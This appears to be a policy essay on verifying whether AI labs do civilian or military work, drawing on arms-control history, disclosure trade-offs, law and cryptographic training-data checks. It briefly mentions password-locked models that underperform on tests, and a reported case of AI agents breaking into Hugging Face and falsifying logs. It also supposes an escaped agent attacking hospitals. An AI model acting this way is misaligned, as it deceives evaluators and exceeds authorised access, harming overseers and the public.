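Separate models would have the most direct effect, but only if the military trained its own from scratch. Adapting a civilian model is far cheaper. If an hour on one chip costs $3, the 166 chip-hours behind the South Korean defence model cost about $500. Pre-training a new model on 2,000 chips for two months would cost nearly $9 million, and the best commercial models cost much more. The military would also have to wait for its own developers to match each commercial advance. An outsider might notice the large training run, but would struggle to confirm that the developers hadn't started from a civilian model's weights.

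Separate staff would cost less, although skilled people are scarce and a lab would need two teams. Job advertisements and security clearances might give an outsider some idea of who works where. Engineers' knowledge is harder to separate, because a researcher who moves from the civilian team to the military one brings the techniques they learned there. Secrecy is another problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that military funding can bring classification rules into university labs, which would limit what scientists publish and whom they work with. Foreign governments would then lose some of the evidence they have now.

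Buildings are the easiest part of a lab for an outsider to see. A lab could keep military fine-tuning in a separate data centre, but it would have to duplicate equipment, and chips would sit idle when one side was less busy. Copying a model between the sites might also leave no sign that a satellite could detect.

It is easy to separate civilian from military work on paper, and past experience gives foreign governments reason to distrust such separation. Kot writes that in the 1990s China reorganised defence conglomerates into corporations that presented themselves as civilian businesses and bought technology abroad. Bego advises technology companies to separate their operations by region, so that a political quarrel in one place doesn't shut down the rest, but warns them against a similar temptation, "sovereignty washing", or claiming more independence than they have. A lab that set up a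 military subsidiary with the same models, engineers and servers would deserve the same suspicion.

The Pentagon's ban on Claude separated a leading lab from a military customer more visibly than any of these measures, though its purpose wasn't to reassure foreigners. Court documents explain the decision, and according to Mondaq the Pentagon asked contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products. But the contractors made those certifications to the Pentagon, and a foreign government can't check them. The ban also doesn't cover the rest of the US government, and the courts may still overturn it.

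## Passing the information on to foreign governments

When a lab reports to its own government, a rival government learns nothing. To reassure the rival, the first government has to pass the information on in a form the rival will believe and keep it current.

Governments often have good reasons to keep such reports to themselves. Companies usually share commercial secrets on the understanding that officials will protect them, and the reports may also reveal weaknesses in the country's own defences. A government could send a summary instead. But the foreign government receiving it already suspects the sender of developing military AI, and would have to trust both the lab that wrote the report and the sender's choice of what to leave out.

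Reports also go out of date quickly. If governments exchanged them every quarter, a lab could start a three-day project like the one by Park and colleagues the day after a truthful report, and the rival might not hear about it for three months.

### Why an unchecked declaration carries little weight

A state with a civilian lab would truthfully declare that the lab does no military work, but a state with a secret military project would make the same declaration to protect the secret.

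In this example, whose figures are all invented, an observer again starts with a 20% probability that a project is military, or odds of 0.25. If every civilian developer makes the declaration and 95% of military developers do too, the likelihood ratio is 0.95, and a declaration lowers the probability only to about 19%. If most military developers were afraid to lie, so that only 30% of them made the declaration, it would lower the probability to about 7%.

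Whether they are afraid depends on the chance of exposure and the penalty. Let B be what a state gains from a successful lie, C what it loses if a rival exposes the lie, and p the probability of exposure. Lying pays if

(1 − p)B > pC, or equivalently p < B / (B + C).

If B is 10 and C is 40, a state can expect to gain from lying whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. It could make its claims more believable by agreeing to a larger penalty, such as losing access to foreign chips if a rival caught it cheating. But even a severe penalty does little to deter lying when the chance of exposure is close to zero, as it may well be for a small fine-tuning project.

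A state's reputation matters too. Karl Mueller discusses how states might reassure one another in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence is roughly AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Mueller argues that reputations change slowly because foreign audiences can nearly always find some word or action that fits their existing suspicions. When a state's words and actions conflict, they go by its actions. So a government's declaration that its labs are civilian probably won't reassure other states much if its defence ministry gives those labs' models to three million staff.

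### The missile treaty and Open Skies

Hickey studies arms control for ways to make information about AI more believable. The main case study is the 1987 INF Treaty, which covered missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted missiles, checked serial numbers and watched both sides destroy them. In Hickey's account, the treaty was possible because both governments considered these missiles destabilising and were confident they could identify them. The United States and China would need a similar consensus about the risks of AI, and Hickey saw none in 2024.

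The treaty is a poor guide to telling civilian from military AI, because these missiles were easy to tell from civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe put them in the "high distinguishability, high integration" group, along with warships. In their view, states inspected weapons in this group for other reasons, often because the weapons were small or mobile and therefore easy to hide. The INF inspectors confirmed a distinction between civilian and military that already existed, and even their neutron test only told one military missile from another.

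The treaty is more useful as an example of how to limit disclosure. Officials on both sides worried that inspectors would use their visits to study other weapons. The treaty therefore ended the inspections after 13 years and left each side to rely on its own intelligence. Ending them made sense because the two countries had destroyed the entire class of missiles, so any that turned up later would be a violation. A lab can make another military model in days, so AI inspections would probably have to continue indefinitely.

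Hickey recognises some of these difficulties. Even if inspectors confirmed which model a weapon was using, the weapon's owner could easily change the software after they left. Hickey also suggests inspecting data centres, but thinks the idea needs more development before anyone can judge whether it would work.

The other analogy is the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military forces. Under Hickey's "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", states would examine the abilities of each other's models through agreed tests and red-teaming.

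A test gives the host much more control than an Open Skies flight. The flight crew might photograph a base that the host had never mentioned, but a tester sees only the model that the host provides. The host could offer its civilian chatbot and keep the military version on another computer. It could also train the chatbot on the test questions, which Hickey says evaluators can't currently rule out, or train it to answer military questions badly unless the user typed a password. Even if the host didn't cheat, a model that passed the test could still be for civilian or military use.

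Hickey would start with allies, which would be easier, but allies need the reassurance least. Hickey also expects exchanges between allies to help their armed forces work together, so China could reasonably see an exchange between the United States and Britain as military cooperation. Starting with allies might still be worthwhile, since they could work out how to run the tests and protect the results before anyone tried them with a rival.

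### What nuclear inspectors could do

Nuclear safeguards are a closer match for AI, because inspectors had to check whether work that looked civilian really was civilian. In 1963 US intelligence agencies reported that the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". An American official explained in 1967 that a country could often find another's nuclear facilities by itself, but usually couldn't tell what was happening inside them without an inspection. Similarly, a government today can often find another country's large data centres, but usually can't tell from the outside what they are being used for.

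Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. They can still do work that could serve either civilian or military purposes, such as enriching uranium and separating plutonium, if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that the purpose is peaceful. They declare their nuclear material to the agency, whose inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. If a state has diverted plutonium to a weapons programme, the inspectors should find less than it declared.

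This kind of accounting would work badly for most AI inputs. The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed for a bomb. A plant that lost that much would have a shortfall in its stock, but a lab can copy its model weights to an army base and still have the originals. Computing time is the nearest equivalent to plutonium, since an hour of a chip's full capacity can't be used twice, but a small military project could fit within the margin of error.

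Nuclear accounting is also limited, because it covers only what a state declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared material. Vaynman and Volpe, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, still think that early commitments made cheating harder. They argue that Iran had more trouble hiding its nuclear work because it had accepted safeguards before it began pursuing the ability to build a weapon.

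In 1967, West German officials feared losing industrial secrets to inspectors, but only secrets about nuclear technology. They raised no concern about the rest of their country's defences, so they were weighing a fairly limited loss against the benefit of reassuring Moscow.

Nuclear inspections gave away little unrelated information because nuclear technology had few uses. Reactors generated electricity, warheads deterred enemies, and both were usually well away from other industries and military units. By contrast, a data centre might serve a bank, a hospital and an air force on the same day, so an inspector with full access could learn about all three. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed as a way to control foundation models.

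### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

In a 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose changing military AI so that outsiders can recognise it more easily. They expect AI will otherwise blur distinctions that are now fairly clear. For instance, a crewless warship needs no cabins or life-support systems, so a robotic cargo ship fitted with missile launchers could look much like any other cargo ship.

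They doubt that one country could impose a solution, since AI is already widespread and American chip restrictions haven't stopped Chinese companies from building competitive models. They also think an agreement between two governments would leave out too many other states and companies. Instead they propose an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and AI companies would agree on common standards and impose stricter rules on everyone else.

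Vaynman and Volpe leave the exact standards to a later study but give some examples. Every military system could run on special chips or carry a digital watermark, a built-in code identifying it as military. Developers could build military systems on computers with no connection to civilian networks. The cartel might also require military systems, but not civilian ones, to explain their decisions in a way people could check. Members would audit these features and could deny military AI or security guarantees to countries that didn't adopt them.

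Leading states might accept this because a visible weapon is better at deterring an enemy than a hidden one. Clear distinctions would also leave them the option of limiting particular weapons later. For companies, Vaynman and Volpe suggest three incentives and give an example of each from another industry:

- *Higher prices.* Wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council sells for more, and some large retailers won't stock anything else. Governments could similarly buy only AI that met the cartel's standards.
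- *Fear of exclusion.* American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them 600 million dollars a year.
- *Government help.* The Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds that finance wars off the market, relies on customs services in 86 countries. No diamond company could provide that itself.

The comparison with wood is the least convincing. People who buy certified wood want to know where it came from, while a defence ministry would pay extra to make its weapons easier for rivals to identify. The chemical industry is a better comparison, but its companies were responding to a treaty governments had already negotiated. Fear of exclusion could bring AI companies into a cartel once one existed, but it doesn't explain why the United States and China would create one.

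A more serious problem is that a watermark only identifies the systems that carry it. A state that wanted to disguise a military model as a civilian one would leave the watermark off, and an inspector who found no watermark would learn very little without another way to check. Hickey raises the related concern that if models identify themselves, their digital identities can be manipulated. Separate chips and buildings would be harder to fake, but somebody would still have to inspect the civilian sites for military work, which brings back the disclosure problem that the cartel was meant to avoid.

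Vaynman and Volpe write in a footnote that cheating could become too tempting for a cartel to survive if a cheater can keep a secret lead for long or gain too much from it while it lasts. In particular, the first country to reach AGI must not gain the power to eliminate its rivals, and disguising weapons that are now easy to recognise must not bring a large or lasting advantage. The rules must also not expose company secrets whose disclosure would weaken the participants.

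Leaders' beliefs about these conditions matter as much as the facts. On 20 November 2026 Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A president who really believes this would have a strong reason to cheat, and would expect other leaders to have the same one.

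### Safety institutes and confidence-building measures

Government bodies that test AI models already share some information with each other. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members have run joint tests to make their methods more consistent. China was not a founding member. That year the American and British institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

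These exchanges show that governments can agree on how to test a model and share at least some of the results. But the institutes mainly study models' abilities and safeguards, so they have little information to exchange about military customers or fine-tuning data. Most of the founding members were American allies or partners. If China joined, its officials could learn how the others test models without learning who the models were for.

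Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, advance notices and regular meetings, are a more modest option. They can reduce misunderstandings without limiting what either side may build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking".

Some measures of this kind are easy to check. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to notify each other at least 24 hours before they launch a long-range ballistic missile, and each can check the other's notice by watching for the launch. Labs could give similar notice of very large training runs. A rival might be able to confirm some of these from a data centre's power use and heat, but it couldn't confirm what the model was for.

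### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The stated purpose of the talks is to exchange views on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the two governments, although Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". According to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from InfoCom in Greece, the White House didn't specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

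On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government would learn how the other tests its models, but not necessarily the results, let alone anything about training data or customers.

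Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The second wording would exclude many smaller operations. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so no agreed text settles which version applies.

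Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI that day but didn't say what they would be. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) concludes that the trip produced mostly agreements to keep talking, and doesn't mention a separate session of the AI dialogue. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

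The promise to keep humans in control concerns how armed forces use AI, so it wouldn't help anyone tell whether a lab's work is civilian. It is also very hard to verify. A drone whose operator approves an attack looks the same from outside as one that chose the target by itself. Even when an operator has to approve, they may approve whatever the machine recommends.

The incident channel could be more relevant to distinguishing civilian from military activity. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent (a program that acts by itself) breaking into computers in the other country. That country's government would need to know whether the intrusion was an accident at a civilian lab or a deliberate attack by an armed force. A prompt warning could stop it from retaliating for an accident.

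But a state that had launched a deliberate attack could also call it an accident. The warning would be more convincing if the sender gave it before the victim noticed the intrusion, helped stop the intrusion, and supplied the agent's records. Even the records might be misleading. VOA reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

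The channel would also need better reporting inside each country. Triolo points out that both governments would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. The American accord with six companies is voluntary, so the US government might not hear about an incident in time to warn the Chinese government.

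### Whether sharing favours the state that is behind

One objection is that the country with better AI has more to lose from sharing information. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. If American officials explained in detail how their best models worked, Chinese labs might catch up sooner. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails for AI because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

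The objection is strong when the information would help someone build a better model, but it is much weaker for warnings. If American officials told China that an AI agent had escaped and was attacking hospital computers, China would learn very little about how to build the agent. It could disconnect the hospitals, and the United States would have a better chance of avoiding a crisis. The same would be true if the warning came from China. McGuire himself thinks that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

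The leading country may also want to reassure its rival in order to protect itself. Mueller compares a state losing the race to AGI with Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. If Chinese leaders thought that an American breakthrough would leave China defenceless, they might consider attacking American data centres before it happened. Credible evidence that the work was civilian could make an attack less likely, although a sufficiently powerful civilian model might frighten them anyway.

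For a government trying to judge a rival's purpose, the trouble is that the easiest information to share is generally the least useful.

| Information shared | How it could help the state that is behind | What it reveals about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an incident | Very little, if it omits technical details | Whether the sender claims it was an accident |
| Testing methods | Better tests for its own models | Almost nothing |
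| Test results | Knowledge of what the leader's models can do | Little |
| Fine-tuning data, scoring rules and customers | Techniques, business plans and perhaps military plans | A good deal, if the information is complete |

The US-China talks have so far focused on the first two rows. Even there, Triolo thinks the incident channel's survival will depend on how well the two governments protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

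## Trade secrets, state secrets and the cost of disclosure

A government may refuse to share information about its labs even when they do only civilian work, because a rival might use it to copy a lab's methods or to choose which data centres to attack.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Rival states could often both save money by agreeing not to arm against each other, but they seldom make such agreements. This is partly because each fears the other will cheat. A state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse because inspections reveal too much. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

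An agreement therefore has to give the observer enough access that the risk of being caught deters cheating, but not so much that the observer would rather break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. If deterrence requires more access than that limit allows, no agreement will work.

In their model, two states share a fixed value for as long as the agreement lasts. In simplified form, let V be that value, X what the inspected state could expect if it shut the inspectors out and armed, and Y what the observer could expect if it broke the agreement and used what it had learned. The agreement can last only if

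X + Y ≤ V.

More access raises Y. If, for example, V were 100 and X were 45, Y couldn't exceed 55. If a list of data centres gave the observer a Y of 50, and access to the computers inside gave it a Y of 60, the inspected state could accept sharing the list but not allowing the access. If the list alone were too vague to deter cheating, the two states would have no agreement.

In the model, an agreement is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. This makes the cryptographic methods in the next section attractive, because they are designed to answer one question and reveal nothing else.

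Iraq shows that a state can look guilty for resisting inspections even when it has no active weapons programme to hide. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that the programmes continued, but presumed that Iraq was good at hiding them. The United States invaded in 2003. Civilian AI labs also have many reasons to keep their files closed, so a lab that refuses to open them may have no military work to hide.

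The model may even understate the problem for AI, because its observer can miss cheating but never accuses an honest state. With AI, false accusations are quite likely, since a lab might hold labelled pictures of missile launchers for arms control research. That risk would give an honest state another reason to keep its labs' files secret.

### What each input would expose

How much a state loses by disclosing information about an AI lab depends partly on what other secrets the lab holds. A lab with only civilian customers has few military secrets to expose. Foreign governments most want to check labs that also supply an army, and those labs have more to expose.

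| Information | What else a rival could learn | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Where the lab finds good data and how it filters them | The lab, and people whose details are in the data |
| Fine-tuning data | Customers' documents, or what an army can and can't detect | Customers, the armed forces, and people in the data |
| Scoring rules | How to train a better model, or how an army plans to fight | The lab and the armed forces |
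| Training recipe | Cheaper or better ways to train | The lab, and its country's economy |
| Weights | The whole model, ready to use | The lab, and anyone a thief uses the model against |
| Chip locations and usage | Which sites to attack, and when the lab trains new models | The government, the lab, and everyone who relies on those sites |
| Customer records | Business plans, and which agencies use which models | The lab and its customers |

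A training recipe could save a competitor years of work but reveals almost nothing about whether a model is meant for civilian or military use, so a lab can reasonably keep it secret. Customer records often reveal a lot about purpose and wouldn't help anyone build a model, so they look like a better place to start sharing information, at least for civilian customers who agree.

Coe and Vaynman treat each state as a single decision-maker, which leaves out conflicts of interest within the country. If a government shares a lab's scoring rules with a rival state, the government gets the diplomatic benefit while the lab loses a trade secret. A hospital patient whose X-ray is in the fine-tuning data doesn't get that benefit and has no say in the decision.

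### Whether AI is in the dead zone

In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe forecast that both problems would be severe for AI. They expected the signs of a system's purpose to be hidden in its code, so an observer would need access to its inner workings. They also expected armies and businesses to use AI so widely that even a limited look could reveal something about other weapons or products. States would therefore refuse to disclose their algorithms, even once they understood AI better.

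States will probably refuse to share information about their AI development. A refusal to disclose fine-tuning data would be more worrying than a refusal to disclose architectures or training recipes, which civilian and military models can have in common. Fine-tuning data can reveal a lab's purpose, but it can also reveal its customers' secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting how states use AI rather than what AI they possess. This needs less access, but a state can respond only after the damage is done. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider a ban on all military AI unworkable but think states might ban some uses. They also suggest regulating features that outsiders can see, such as a weapon's size or payload. Neither approach would help a government judge what a lab is developing.

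Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They make an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites could see, and the economy wouldn't depend on superintelligence before it existed. A government could also run its army's AI on computers outside those data centres, so inspectors there would learn little about the army.

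They add that the checks needn't be perfect. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the probability that the other state holds back, restraint pays when

10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p),

or whenever p is at least one in nine. However, the answer depends heavily on the prize for winning. If racing alone were worth 9.5, p would have to be at least two-thirds, and if it were worth more than 10, restraint would never pay. A leader who thinks that whoever gets superintelligence first wins everything may well see the choice that way.

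One objection is that a superintelligence project wouldn't stay separate from the economy. The Manhattan Project released few useful products while building the first atomic bombs. A superintelligence project would probably produce a series of increasingly capable models, and its owners would have good reason to sell them to businesses and armed forces. Inspectors would then find the same mixture of trade and state secrets as in any other large lab. The owners could keep the models to themselves, but they would lose the income and perhaps frighten their rivals more.

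Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that such a project would also be harder to spot if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. Their agreement would stop the project whether its purpose was civilian or military, so nobody would need to tell the two apart. That may be sensible for superintelligence, but it doesn't help with ordinary models.

### The anti-satellite talks

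The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, but the talks failed because of problems with both detection and disclosure. Detection was difficult because civilian spacecraft could also serve as weapons. In June 1979, while these talks were making little progress, the two governments signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles, which were easier to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the anti-satellite talks stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December.

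Inspections might have helped with detection, but the Reagan administration told Congress in a 1984 report that giving Soviet inspectors access to American space systems could create "an unacceptable risk" of exposing protected information and could also harm civilian uses of space. Reagan (1984) wrote in the accompanying letter that he was sending some of the details separately in a classified version, so the public couldn't see all the evidence behind the argument for secrecy.

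The United States also needed an unusually reliable way to detect cheating. According to a government statement in the CIA's online archive, the country and its allies relied on only a few satellites, so even small-scale cheating could pose a disproportionate risk. A rival's small fine-tuning project may be less dangerous than an attack on one of those satellites. If so, governments could tolerate missing some of these projects and manage with less access.

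Disclosure may not have been the only reason for the failure. The United States successfully tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1985, so some officials may have found verification a convenient objection to a ban they didn't want.

Asking for access can also invite a similar request in return. In the 1960s, American officials considered inspecting rocket launches to enforce a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. They decided against it partly because the Soviet Union might then have asked to inspect launches of American spy satellites. If the US government asked for a Chinese lab's customer list today, the Chinese government could ask which models the Pentagon uses.

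### Chemical inspections

Chemical plants also posed a detection problem. Sarin, a nerve agent, and ethylene glycol, a common industrial chemical, are both clear, colourless and odourless liquids. Many plants can also use the same equipment to make civilian and military products. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has one of the most intrusive inspection systems of any arms control treaty.

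Governments began negotiating the chemical weapons ban in 1980, and the Soviet Union accepted compulsory on-site inspections in 1987. The negotiators then had to decide what to do about thousands of civilian plants with trade secrets, and about military sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. They settled on "managed access", which lets inspectors enter any site, but the host may lock data in a safe and cover sensitive equipment.

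Chemical companies helped write the procedures that protected their secrets, but they also made concessions. Vaynman and Volpe found that governments had to persuade the industry to accept intrusive checks. Many companies were already used to government inspectors, and the technology was old enough that competitors would learn little from a visit.

Biotechnology companies had more to lose from inspections because they were making valuable discoveries that they wanted to keep secret. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it in ways that other countries found hard to detect. When governments later tried to add inspections, the industry strongly opposed them. The attempt failed in the early 2000s, partly because of this opposition and partly because of disputes over export controls and defensive research.

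AI labs seem closer to the biotechnology companies, since their newest methods are often their most valuable secrets. Protecting military secrets is harder with AI than with either chemicals or biotechnology. Chemical weapons belonged to small specialist units, so inspecting them exposed little about the rest of an army, whereas armed forces may use the same AI model in many departments.

Managed access would also hide more in an AI lab than in a chemical plant. A chemist can identify a nerve agent from a sample without learning how the whole plant works, but nobody has an equivalent test for a military model. An inspector could still learn something if the lab hid its weights and training recipe but showed its scoring rules and samples of its fine-tuning data. If the lab also hid a dataset, it might be hiding the only evidence of military work.

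### Daley's feedback loop

Fear of disclosure can also feed on itself. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would tell each other about every training run above a certain size. Inspectors would check the reports against chip inventories and records of how the chips were used. Daley describes a loop:

1. The inspected state fears espionage and restricts access.
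2. With less access, the observer remains unsure whether the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which makes espionage more likely.

Even modest reports could reveal a lot. A series of chip-use totals may show how often a lab runs experiments, and records of breakdowns may show how reliable a country's data centres are. A rival could combine these with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers. It could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley therefore thinks better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach, because the inspected state has to allow for everything the technology might reveal.

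The third step is political. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Scientists could estimate how often they would confuse an underground explosion with an earthquake, but they couldn't decide how much doubt was acceptable. Opponents could always point to a way to cheat, such as muffling an explosion in a huge cavern. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

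The loop could be worse for information about purpose. Daley's agreement covers only the size of training runs, and an observer would also need to see data and customers to know what the runs were for. But the loop doesn't always prevent an agreement, since the chemical negotiators found a level of access that both sides could accept. No such agreement exists for AI yet, so Daley's argument rests on historical comparisons.

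Daley's main remedy is "filterability". A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley also suggests that independent teams test ways of cheating in advance so that opponents can't keep inventing new ones, but expects this to slow the process rather than end it. Daley considers filterability unproven against a determined state, and filterability also can't control what spies learn from other sources.

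### Legal barriers and ways around them

Even if a lab and its government wanted to share information, several laws could prevent it.

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A lab that gave its training recipe to a foreign government that had no duty to keep it confidential could lose trade secret protection for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that if the government disclosed a company's trade secrets after promising to protect them, it could owe the company compensation.

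The lab could redact the sensitive parts, but a redacted list is weak evidence of a civilian purpose. Two redacted entries could hide the defence data that Park and colleagues used, one for the field manuals and one for the questions and answers.

*Classification.* Executive Order 13526 of 2009 lets American officials classify national security information that the government owns, produces or controls. This wouldn't normally cover a lab's commercial files, but it could cover the lab's work for the army. Officials can also classify a collection of individually harmless facts, such as a register of the models each military unit uses. Export controls may apply too, because showing controlled technology to a foreign inspector can count as an export.

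Supervised access is one way round this. A panel that both governments trust could read the files and report only its conclusion. The foreign government would learn much less than if it read the files itself, and would have to trust the panel's judgement about ambiguous cases. Daley suggests a similar panel for testing ways to cheat, which would publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are.

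The US Freedom of Information Act lets almost anyone, including foreign companies, request federal records. It exempts confidential business information, and in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) the Supreme Court interpreted that exemption broadly. A lab's reports to the government are therefore less likely to be released than the lab might fear, but officials and courts still decide what qualifies. Congress could exempt all reports about AI inputs, but journalists and researchers would then lose a chance to check them, and foreign governments couldn't learn from what they might have published.

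A European lab would take a considerable legal risk if it let Chinese officials search its training data, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok 530 million euros in a case about giving staff in China access to European users' data. A lab could remove names and blur faces first, but this might also remove the evidence the officials need. A dataset for tracking particular people could look like ordinary street photography once nobody in it was recognisable.

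Rival companies can break competition law by exchanging information about customers, prices or plans. Labs could send their records to a neutral body that published only totals, but a total could easily hide a single military customer. A legal safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they follow certain rules, would let labs share more. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did this for warnings about computer attacks. It covered a narrow kind of information, and a similar law for AI would protect only the kinds it listed. If those included customer information, labs might use the exchange to divide up the market.

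None of these protections would help much once a rival state had the information. An American court can punish an official who leaks a lab's secrets, but it has little power over a Chinese ministry that passes them to a Chinese lab.

### Theft from the recipients

A recipient can also lose information without meaning to. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email account of US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, according to a report the US Cyber Safety Review Board published the following year. Biden later chose her department to receive the labs' reports.

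Every additional recipient gives thieves another target. Suppose each office that holds a lab's files has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year. With one office the risk is 5%, but with ten it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

if the breaches are independent. The offices with the weakest security probably matter most, and the lab can't choose who works in them.

The lab could reduce the risk by letting inspectors read the files only on its premises, without taking copies. But the inspectors would have less time with the files and couldn't run their own software on them. They also couldn't go back to the same files a year later if they became suspicious, unless the lab had kept them unchanged. Requiring the lab to keep them would solve that problem, but would leave them there for someone to steal.

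## Proving claims about inputs without revealing them

If a lab never hands over its files, nobody can steal them from the recipient. Researchers are therefore developing ways for a lab to prove a claim about its inputs, such as that it trained a model only on certain records, without revealing the records. These methods work only if the lab commits to an account of its data and code before checking begins.

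### Committing to data and code

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A lab can therefore commit to a file by sending someone its hash. The lab can keep the contents secret, but if it later produces an altered version, the hashes won't match.

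A lab could commit to the inputs of a training run in four steps:

1. It adds a secret random number to each record in the dataset and hashes the result.
2. It hashes these hashes together in pairs, then does the same with the results, until only one hash is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree.
3. It hashes the training code, the settings and the starting weights.
4. It sends the final hashes to the checker before training begins.

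The random numbers stop a checker from guessing what a record contains. Without them, the checker could hash a public American field manual and see whether the result matched the record's hash.

The tree lets the lab reveal one record without revealing the others. For a dataset of a million records, the lab hands over that record, its random number and about 20 other hashes. The checker uses them to recompute the final hash and compares it with the one the lab sent earlier.

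A lab could commit to a harmless dataset and then train on a different one, so the checker also needs evidence that the committed data produced the model.

### Testing the training log

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed an early method for checking claims about training data. They noted that countries developing military AI may not trust one another's claims. The lab gives the checker a transcript containing the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The checker then runs three kinds of test.

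*The random seed.* Training normally starts from random weights and takes the records in random order. A dishonest lab could choose these to make a false dataset seem to lead to the real model. Choi and colleagues make the lab derive them from a number called a seed, which depends on the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the records, and r is a number the lab chooses so it can run more than one experiment. Changing even one record changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data. The lab therefore can't easily invent a second dataset that fits the weights it already has.

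The checker can test for memorisation, because a model tends to do slightly better on records it has just trained on. The checker compares the model's errors on the records the lab claims to have used with its errors on records held out of training. The gap should jump at the first checkpoint after training on the claimed records. If it doesn't, the lab probably didn't use them.

*Retraining.* The checker repeats a short segment of the training and compares the resulting weights with the lab's next checkpoint. Computer hardware introduces small variations, so the checker has to allow some tolerance.

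The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps. With a sample of 1% of the records, the seed and memorisation tests required about 1.3% of the computing used for training, not counting retraining. The tests caught simulated labs that had joined two training runs together or claimed data they hadn't used.

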